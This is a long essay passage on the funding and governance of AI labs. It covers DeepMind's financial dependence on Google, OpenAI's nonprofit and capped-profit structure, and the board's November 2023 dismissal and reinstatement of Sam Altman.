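Every year DeepMind depended on a written promise from Google to support it for at least another twelve months. DeepMind's accounts for 2016 include one, and the directors relied on it when they declared that the company could pay its debts. They still relied on such a promise in the 2022 accounts. Such letters are routine for subsidiaries that lose money, but few laboratories in DeepMind's position could have survived long without one.

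| Year | Turnover, £ million | Profit or loss, £ million |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | −282 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 61 |

The figures for 2017 are Hodson's, and the rest come from DeepMind's accounts. The £32 million that DeepMind held just before the sale would have covered less than a month of its 2019 losses. Google had been lending it money to cover the shortfall. In 2019 Google's Irish unit waived a loan of £1.1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020). The sums mattered much less to DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, because DeepMind's loss that year was about 2 percent of Alphabet's profit.

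DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2021) showed its first profit, but DeepMind had not begun to support itself. Its turnover consisted of payments from other Alphabet companies for research, and DeepMind calculated its fee by adding a margin to its expenses, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023). In 2022 it spent £1,010 million and charged £1,081 million, a margin of 7 percent. At a constant margin, spending more would increase its profit, so the profit is little evidence of what an outside customer would have paid. By 2022, other Alphabet companies employed DeepMind's whole workforce.

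Google's computers would have been nearly as hard for DeepMind to replace as its money. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, ran on chips Google had designed for its own use. Google later let outsiders rent such chips, but only through its cloud service. DeepMind (2020) reported rising costs for technical infrastructure. If DeepMind had left Google, it would have had to rent Google's chips or move its research to other machines.

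In principle, outside investors could have replaced Google's money. DeepMind lost about £1.2 billion between 2017 and 2019, and would have lost roughly £1.65 billion if Alphabet had stopped buying its research. Some investors might well have risked that much on Hassabis and his team. But DeepMind couldn't sell them shares without the consent of its only shareholder. Investors would have had to fund a new company instead, and the founders and staff would have joined it without DeepMind's code and patents.

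### The end of the talks

In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort to win a more autonomous structure was over, according to the report on Slashdot. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* identifies this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and includes DeepMind's reply that it still had "operational autonomy". That may be a fair description of its daily work, but the founders had wanted to limit Google's power, and Google was now reviewing itself.

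Google's reasons largely have to be inferred. Under the founders' plan, it would have kept paying for technology it no longer controlled, which its executives would have found hard to justify to Alphabet's shareholders. AI was also becoming central to Google's products, which made DeepMind much harder to give away than when it was mainly known for software that played Atari games. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had been describing the company's future as "AI first" since 2016.

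The founders also had less bargaining power than before. In 2019 Hodson described several sources of that power. Many researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather employ them than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's successes brought Google good publicity, and Larry Page, who ran Alphabet, sympathised with Hassabis. In December 2019 Page stepped down, Pichai took over Alphabet as well as Google, and Suleyman left DeepMind for a job at Google.

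The threat of a mass departure was probably the founders' best remaining leverage, but it was hard to use. Leaving would have meant abandoning years of work, and Hodson thought Hassabis was unlikely to leave because he cared so much about the research. A source also told Hodson that Alphabet had postponed the founders' final payments from the sale by two years, which gave them another reason to stay.

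### How far the need for money explains the outcome

DeepMind's founders gave up their formal rights of control in a single day, when they sold the company to Google in 2014. There were no later funding rounds in which they could have lost control gradually to new investors. They sold partly because Hassabis wanted to work on a scale that DeepMind's own resources would not allow, although the company wasn't short of cash in 2013.

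Once Google owned DeepMind, its shares were enough to defeat the later proposals. It could have refused them even if DeepMind had been profitable, much as Magnum overrode the board of Ben & Jerry's. But DeepMind's need for money made leaving expensive. A laboratory that could fund itself might have left with its staff and started again, whereas DeepMind had an extreme form of resource dependence, relying on Google for funds, computers and revenue.

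Having one rich funder protected DeepMind from some pressures. It could lose hundreds of millions of pounds a year and still work on games and protein structures, and Hodson judged in 2019 that Google had not interfered much. A laboratory that had to raise money from investors every year or two might have had less freedom. But DeepMind kept this freedom only as long as it suited Google, and the founders had no other funder to give them leverage over Google.

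Competition is a weaker explanation for the 2021 decision, which came 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It better explains the next step, in April 2023, when Google DeepMind announced that it was combining DeepMind with Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, to speed up progress. Hassabis became head of the combined unit.

Since the talks failed, Hassabis has had to rely on his influence as an executive at Google instead of a separate legal structure. There is a reasonable case for this, because an executive who runs the research hears about problems early and can change plans before anyone votes on them, which part-time trustees rarely can. If DeepMind had become a separate company in 2021, he might also have had no say over the AI that Google built elsewhere. But Google decides who holds his position and what powers come with it.

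In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He said the decision was his own and would give him time to "help influence what is to come". His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai. Hassabis may still have a great deal of influence, but he no longer manages the people who build the models, and nothing in the reported arrangement gives him a veto over their release.

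Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left at the same time with several colleagues to start a public benefit corporation, Discovery Loop. He told the New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its computing.

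## OpenAI's nonprofit and its cap on investors' profits

OpenAI began with the independence that DeepMind's founders had failed to win from Google, because no shareholder could dismiss its board. But it also had no rich owner to pay for its research, and within two years its founders had decided that donations would not be enough. In 2019 they moved most of the staff into a new company that could take investors' money, limited what those investors could earn, and left the nonprofit's board in charge.

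### The $1 billion pledge

Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million before Musk urged them to announce $1 billion. By March 2024 the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). The total of roughly $135 million exceeded the first target but was only about a seventh of the pledge. OpenAI published these figures to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, but Musk's own figure for his donations, more than $44 million, is consistent with them.

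In the early years OpenAI depended on Musk's money much more than these totals suggest. In February 2016 Altman asked him for $20 million a year for three years, in an email indexed by The Tech Emails Files. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, published in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash. When Musk withheld money during that year's negotiations, Reid Hoffman paid for salaries and operations.

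### What the founders expected computing to cost

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that they would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought OpenAI could ultimately build AGI "with less than $10B in hardware", a limit more than 500 times the first year's cost.

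In the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Sutskever argued that large clusters had become more useful. They had once let a laboratory run many small experiments at the same time, but this was a modest advantage, so universities could keep up with Google. Researchers had now learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, and Sutskever believed that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 processors.

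Brockman wrote in November 2017 that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not make it move faster. He and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. So the nonprofit might have covered its costs for another year or two, and the founders' case for a for-profit company rested on what they expected to need after that.

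### The for-profit proposals of 2017

In July 2017 Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. They were also discussing a merger with Cerebras, a start-up that designed AI chips. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat leading players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.

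Later that month Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison with OpenAI, wrote down what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They hoped to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start. Musk could have nearly full control for two or three years if he gave the company five to ten hours a week, but power had to be distributed afterwards. They would not accept one person having absolute control of AGI. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

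The talks went on anyway. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50 and 60 percent of the equity. On 13 September he proposed that the first investors, mostly himself, appoint four directors and that holders of common stock elect three, initially Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. He wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members. At 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, and he thought that if everyone else was against him, he should probably lose.

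Musk's rules did not guarantee that the board would grow. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of his four appointees could have kept the board at seven members and preserved his majority.

On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever withdrew in an email that warned against creating a potential dictator. They also criticised Altman, saying they could not understand why he cared so much about becoming chief executive, and admitted that the prospect of financial gain had stopped them from pressing Musk about control. Musk ended the discussions within minutes and refused to give any more money until they firmly committed to staying. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes this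 as the power struggle that led to Altman becoming chief executive.

The founders considered a for-profit company because they expected computing to be expensive. That expense explains less about the quarrel over control, since Musk was both a founder and the main investor, and either role could explain his terms. But Brockman and Sutskever turned down their largest funder because of the power he wanted, and OpenAI raised money elsewhere.

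### How each side reads the emails

Musk says his co-founders hid their plans from him. In his court filing, as OpenAI quotes it, he says he made it a condition that a new company serve the nonprofit's purpose and that the whole project stay "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". The filing also quotes Brockman's private notes of November 2017. After a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman concluded that "we truly want the b-corp", the founders' term for a public benefit corporation. He wrote that they could not claim to be committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He added that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

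OpenAI replies that Musk agreed to a for-profit and left because he could not control it. In the fuller notes of a September 2017 call, he asks how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also "B-corp or C-corp or something". OpenAI says his staff knew what Brockman and Sutskever preferred. It also says that Musk later demanded that the two commit to the nonprofit, give him two more board seats and promise not to quit for a time, and that they never agreed, so they broke no promise to him.

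The documents support part of each account. Musk did not object in principle to a for-profit in 2017, and he had registered one. But Brockman's notes show that he and Sutskever wanted Musk out, still hoped for a company without him and worried that he could fairly accuse them of dishonesty. Both accounts come from parties to a lawsuit, and the notes are one man's record of conversations in which several people kept changing their minds. When Musk heard in October 2022 that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he called it "a bait and switch". Altman answered that "this feels bad", but that he had seen no alternative given the capital required.

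### Digital coins, Tesla and Musk's departure

In January 2018 the founders considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. OpenAI says the plan was to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary and that Musk at first agreed to it. Members of OpenAI's safety team had many concerns about it. By the end of the month Musk had rejected the idea because he thought OpenAI would lose its credibility.

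Musk favoured Tesla, his car company, as a source of money. On 31 January Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work at Tesla, wrote in an email that OpenAI was "burning cash" and could not compete with Google on its existing funding. He thought a for-profit OpenAI would attract investment but that investors "might exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". He suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow", with revenue from self-driving cars paying for research. Musk forwarded the email and commented that Karpathy was "exactly right".

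OpenAI says Musk's proposal came with an immediate budget of $1 billion, rising exponentially. It would also have put OpenAI in much the same position as DeepMind, with one rich parent company whose leaders could change their minds. Brockman and Sutskever had already objected in September that Tesla's duty to maximise shareholders' returns did not fit OpenAI's mission. The staff also did not want to work at Tesla.

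Musk left the board in February 2018. He told the staff that he supported their search for billions of dollars a year but planned to pursue advanced AI at Tesla. That December he wrote that without a dramatic change in its resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions a year immediately.

In January 2018 Brockman reported an "appetite for donations" among the people he had approached, but a "very large appetite for investments". He still wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, because its fiduciary duty "should be to humanity".

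### The Charter of 2018

OpenAI put that phrase in its Charter, a short statement of principles released in April 2018. In it, OpenAI declares that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, and the person owed it can normally sue. Because humanity cannot sue, enforcement again falls to the attorneys general.

The Charter also promises that if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The founders feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety. OpenAI will settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

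This promise is unusual for a laboratory, but OpenAI's own leaders would decide whether a rival shared their values, whether it was careful enough and how close it was to success. They could honestly avoid the obligation by being a little more optimistic about their own work than about their rival's. The promise would also become harder to keep as OpenAI took on investors, staff with equity and suppliers with computing contracts, who would all lose if it stopped.

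Another part of the Charter made that expense likely. It argues that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any effect on how AGI changes society, and it anticipates "needing to marshal substantial resources".

### The structure of March 2019

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership. The nonprofit was the general partner, which runs the business, and the investors and employees were limited partners, who contribute money or work but have no part in management. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed to raise billions of dollars and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between raising capital and serving its mission. Altman had sent Musk an earlier draft with a blunter explanation: "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit."

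The partnership had four main protections for the nonprofit's purpose:

- *Control.* The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors received no right to elect directors.
- *Priority of the mission.* The company's primary duty was to advance the Charter. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Their paperwork opened with this warning in a large purple box.
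- *Limits on directors' interests.* Only a minority of the directors could hold a stake in the partnership at one time. Where the interests of the limited partners and the mission might conflict, only directors without a stake could vote. These decisions included any payout to investors and employees.
- *A cap on returns.* Investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed multiple, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit.

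The first two protections gave the board strong formal powers. Altman later told Musk that the structure even let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". Before the launch, he had assured Musk that investors understood "they should never expect a profit".

The third fell short of strict trustee control because up to three of the eight directors could hold stakes. They had to stand aside from decisions that involved a conflict of interest, but somebody first had to recognise the conflict. It was plain in a vote on payouts, but a vote on the pace of research might have looked like ordinary business even though it affected the value of everyone's shares. The rule also covered only stakes in OpenAI LP. Three of the eight directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, ran the company that the board supervised, and Hoffman's charitable foundation was an investor.

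### The cap in numbers

For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the amount invested. A year earlier, Altman was considering a cap of 50 times for a group of large companies that seemed willing to invest just to get access to OpenAI. TechCrunch calculated in 2019 that, with the 100-times cap, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the limit only after receiving $1 billion.

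Suppose 100 investors each put $10 million into a hypothetical company, for a total of $1 billion, and share all the profits equally until they reach the cap of 100 times their investment. The nonprofit receives only what the company pays out beyond that $100 billion. If total payouts are D, and D is more than $100 billion, the nonprofit receives D − $100 billion.

| Total profits paid out | Each investor receives | Nonprofit receives | Nonprofit's share |
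|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | Nothing | 0 percent |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | 0 percent |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | $100 billion | 50 percent |
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $900 billion | 90 percent |

If the company pays its investors $20 billion, they have made 20 times their money, a superb result for a start-up, and the cap has not affected them. It starts to matter only when payouts reach $100 billion. OpenAI intended this, and the cap was "designed to be relevant if we succeed in creating AGI", according to a statement quoted in *Microsoft has invested $1 billion in research lab OpenAI*.

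TechCrunch thought that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have served many of the same goals, but that depends on the venture's chance of success. If the venture will either reach the cap or pay nothing, and its chance of success is p, an investor breaks even on average when the cap is 1/p. A cap of 20 is enough for investors who see at least a 5 percent chance, while a cap of 100 can attract those who see only 1 percent. A high cap was perhaps easier to justify in 2019 than it looks now, since Musk had just put the chance of success at zero.

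The cap did little to weaken the profit motive in everyday decisions. Until returns reached $100 billion, each extra dollar of profit was worth as much to investors as in an ordinary company. Above that point, investors had no financial reason to want more, so the cap could have reduced the pressure to take risks for enormous gains.

OpenAI expected to offer later investors a lower multiple, but they could still receive more in total because later rounds raise more money. If the invented company raises another $10 billion with a cap of 20 times their investment, the new investors may receive up to $200 billion. The nonprofit then gets nothing until the company has paid out $300 billion, and its share of $1 trillion falls from 90 to 70 percent. Each round therefore raises the amount the company must pay investors before the nonprofit receives anything, even with a stricter cap.

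### Microsoft's $1 billion

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). The two companies would also develop new supercomputers together. Fortune (2019) pointed out that part of the money might return to Microsoft as payments for its cloud service.

These ties were much closer than any OpenAI had accepted before. The marketing duties in Microsoft's draft terms of 2016 had made Musk "feel nauseous". Microsoft dropped them and agreed to Musk's proposal that either side could leave at any time. An exclusive contract for systems that the two companies would build together was far harder to leave.

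Microsoft also became the preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. In March OpenAI had told the public that it was focusing "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products" and hoped to wait until it had created safe AGI before working out how to earn a return. The draft that Altman sent to Musk had allowed for licensing in the meantime, but the published version left this out. Brockman saw no contradiction, and told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse any licence that conflicted with its mission.

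The exclusion of AGI was meant to keep the most important technology for the nonprofit. In September 2025, TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* reported that the board could decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would then end. In a 2023 sketch that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined the board then paying investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity.

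The board would have found this power difficult to use. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", and people could easily disagree about whether a system meets that definition. Declaring AGI would also have ended the commercial relationship with OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, probably when OpenAI needed the most computing power. Willison concluded that a new agreement in April 2026 had ended the clause.

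### A rising cap and the complaint about investors

OpenAI may have loosened the cap long before abolishing it in October 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites 2023 reports in The Information and The Economist that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, though its author found no acknowledgement of the change by OpenAI. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would pass 200 times within four years and reach about 619 times after ten. In the invented company with only its first investors, the nonprofit would then receive nothing from the first $619 billion, and its share of $1 trillion would be 38 percent instead of 90 percent.

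OpenAI's leaders came to see its structure as an obstacle to raising money. Fortune (2024) reported in December that the unusual design was hindering the company, and that OpenAI planned to become a more conventional one. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* cites reports that contracts allowed investors in the last two funding rounds to demand their money back, $26.6 billion plus interest, if OpenAI did not remove the nonprofit's controls by certain deadlines.

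This is better evidence than OpenAI's own statements, because investors usually have to give something up to obtain such a right. But it concerns the nonprofit's control more than the cap. The cap should have troubled early investors most, since they had bought in cheaply. In the invented company, it starts to limit returns at a valuation of $100 billion, and in February 2024 investors already valued the real OpenAI at $80 billion. Someone who bought at that price, with returns capped at 20 times their investment, would not reach the cap until the company was worth $1.6 trillion, even before dilution. New investors might still have disliked the cap if they were betting on an extraordinary outcome, or because it was hard to value.

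Altman gave another reason in a letter of May 2025, writing that the capped-profit structure had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort". If several laboratories share the market, none of them may earn enough for the cap to matter. The nonprofit's claim on profits above the cap would then be worth less, but the cap would also cost investors very little.

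## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were to lose their seats. The episode is the main test so far of whether trustees with clear legal authority can carry through a decision at a company that depends on outsiders for money and computing power.

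### The board's legal position

The board had six members that morning. Altman, Greg Brockman, who chaired it, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, all worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd had left earlier in the year, and nobody had replaced them. The four votes of Sutskever and the three outsiders were enough on a board of six, but would have been one short of a majority on a board of nine.

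The board's legal right to act was fairly clear. The bylaws let a majority remove any director at any time, with or without cause, according to an article republished by AIPressRoom. Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, described how the board's authority extended to the business. The nonprofit owned the general partner of OpenAI's partnership, and the general partner also managed the company below the partnership, in which Microsoft had its stake. That company's operating agreement advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

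Altman had presented the board's power to dismiss him as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023 (Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

### The directors' reasons

OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement gave no examples. Many of the details emerged only in 2026, when witnesses testified in Musk's lawsuit.

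Sutskever told the court that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". At the board's request, he had compiled it into a 52-page document, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. In Toner's account, the dismissal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single incident. She also testified that she had learnt of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, which didn't surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts that a poorly informed superior will lose real authority long before anyone challenges her formal authority.

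In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI released a summary in March 2024 but did not publish the lawyers' report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. According to the summary, the previous board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

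The directors' accounts are largely consistent with this. Toner wrote twelve days after the dismissal that it had been about the board's ability to supervise the company, and she denied that the directors wanted to slow OpenAI's work. But distrust of a chief executive is hard to separate from safety when the directors learn about safety mainly through him. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth. The review's finding is good evidence against the rumours at the time that the directors were reacting to one dangerous system, but it is much weaker evidence that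 the dismissal had nothing to do with their mission.

The review also partly vindicated the old board. WilmerHale found that the board's public statement was accurate and that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The first two findings are more credible because the new directors had little reason to want them.

### From Friday to Tuesday

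The board made Murati interim chief executive and took the chairmanship from Brockman, who resigned within hours. Several senior researchers left with him. Over the weekend OpenAI's executives and some of its investors pressed the directors to reinstate Altman and resign. The directors reportedly agreed in principle on Saturday but let a deadline pass.

Meanwhile, Murati was trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. They also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who confirmed the talks in court, said he was "not excited" about the idea, and the companies did not merge.

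Microsoft offered that night to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. On Monday almost the entire staff threatened to accept. Sutskever signed their letter and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. The other three directors still opposed Altman and could outvote Sutskever, but he had been the only AI researcher and the only OpenAI employee on their side. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman.

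### Where the pressure came from

The staff letter first had 505 signatures and soon had 721, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Majority of OpenAI employees say they'll quit and join Microsoft*. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97 percent) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded their resignation. The staff wrote only that they "may choose to resign" themselves, and the directors were at first prepared to find out how many would.

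OpenAI had paid its staff partly in shares, so fundraising gave them some of their reasons for threatening to leave. Their power to leave did not come from fundraising, because any employer can face a walkout.

Altman's dismissal put in doubt a sale of employees' shares, in which Thrive Capital was about to lead the purchase at a reported valuation of about $86 billion. Aprill and colleagues remark that the employees' letter might have meant more if its signatories had not been hoping to profit from the sale. The sale also gave employees who did not care who ran the company a reason to sign. If 50 colleagues left, the remaining staff could still sell their shares, but if 700 left, those shares might be worthless. Once most people had signed, the safest way for employees to protect their shares was to help force the board out quickly.

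Microsoft finished the legal work for a new subsidiary within 24 hours of the dismissal, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied in court that he had demanded Altman's return, but acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft (Atkins 2026, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*). The offer, which would come to about $38 million each if spread over all 770 OpenAI employees, removed most of the risk from resigning.

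Other companies were recruiting too. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff of Salesforce promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. A rich competitor can make such an offer without having invested in OpenAI, but Microsoft's investment gave it a much stronger reason to keep the team together. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk.

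OpenAI was "entirely dependent" on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models, according to Fortune (2023). This dependence came directly from the deals through which OpenAI had raised money since 2019. The directors could hardly run OpenAI against Microsoft's wishes, and they would have known this without any threat to withdraw the service. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. GeekWire reported that Nadella told the court his company could not build two supercomputers and had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" for its core technology. This should have given the board some leverage, but Microsoft would need the nonprofit much less if it could hire the people who built the technology.

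Venture capital funds explored legal action to reverse the dismissal, and one person at a fund told the Financial Times that it "could come as soon as tomorrow". Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to quit. This pressure resulted from OpenAI's fundraising, but it was probably the weakest form of pressure, because the investors had signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns. Thrive had more influence as the buyer of the staff's shares than as a possible plaintiff.

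OpenAI's customers also began to approach two competitors, Anthropic and Cohere. These customers were a source of pressure because OpenAI had a successful product, and they would have been just as nervous if donors had funded its development.

### Whether capital overruled the trustees

Toner's testimony is the best evidence that Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's whole staff influenced the board. She said the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. Until then the directors may have been willing to let the company fail. In their letter, quoted by DailyAI, staff complained that the board had told OpenAI's leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

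That position made sense as long as refusing to give in would stop the work, or at least scatter it. After Microsoft's offer, the same people would probably have continued it inside Microsoft, where no charity could dismiss anyone. The directors then had to choose between Altman under a nonprofit board they had not picked and Altman under no nonprofit board. Given their mission, it was reasonable to give in.

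The case against the directors themselves is also strong. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) reported that Sutskever later agreed the process "seemed rushed". Nadella called it "amateur city" and said that nobody had clearly explained the dismissal to him. He had an obvious interest in Altman's return, but Shear, whom the directors had appointed, also threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. The directors had a 52-page dossier but did not convince him.

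Some trial witnesses blamed bad legal advice, while governance experts thought poor governance the likelier cause, according to Atkins (2026).

The directors' most serious mistake may have been choosing Murati as Altman's successor. She had discussed Altman's conduct with Sutskever "for a long time", and she testified that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). If she had defended the dismissal, the executives might have split and many of the staff might have waited. Instead she worked to reverse it. She said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without Altman's return, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Toner has described her as waiting to see which side would win without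 realising that she would decide it.

Better preparation might not have been enough. Warning Microsoft or the senior staff would have made the board look more competent, but it would also have given Altman time to organise. Many employees might have seen even a full account of the evidence as a quarrel among executives, and they would still have had shares to sell.

The letter shows that 97 percent of employees wanted the crisis to end on Altman's terms, but not how many of them trusted him. Many no doubt did, and thought the directors had treated him unfairly. But Murati and Sutskever, who had both complained about his honesty, also ended up supporting his return. Sutskever told the court, "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." Others could have signed for the same reason, and Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not back Altman.

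Sutskever's financial stake doesn't establish his motives either. In May 2026, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion, he valued his stake at about $7 billion. If the stake had grown in line with the company, it was worth around $700 million in November 2023. He voted to dismiss Altman despite that stake, and changed his mind when both his fortune and his life's work were at risk.

Poor preparation best explains why almost everyone turned against the board within three days. The board couldn't wait for tempers to cool, most likely because OpenAI depended on outside capital. If donors had given OpenAI the same billions without conditions, and it had bought its own computers and paid its staff in cash, the staff would have had no share sale to protect and Microsoft would have had no investment to rescue. The staff might still have rebelled, and Google or Salesforce could have hired some of them.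 But the directors would have had a better chance of holding out, though it is impossible to say how much better.

Investors gained no votes, which suggests that they did not simply take power from the trustees. Microsoft received a seat for a non-voting observer. Altman gained the most, as he negotiated over who would supervise him. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed him about his conditions for returning, which included the removal of the original board and Nadella's approval of a new one, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. Altman replied that he had returned at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people". Whatever his motives, the investors' money and Microsoft's computers gave him leverage he could not have had alone.

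### The new board and its power to dismiss

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The old directors got two concessions in return for leaving. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

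Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when WilmerHale finished its work. Three new directors with experience of running large organisations also joined: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, formerly of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, formerly of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. The board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a committee on OpenAI's mission. The hotline could help the board get the kind of information the old board had lacked, since staff no longer had to approach a director in person.

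None of this reduced the board's legal right to dismiss Altman. OpenAI made dismissing him harder only in October 2025, when new bylaws required two thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors to vote for it, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). All three of the old board's outside directors voted for the dismissal, which would have met even that standard, so the voting rule was not why the board lost.

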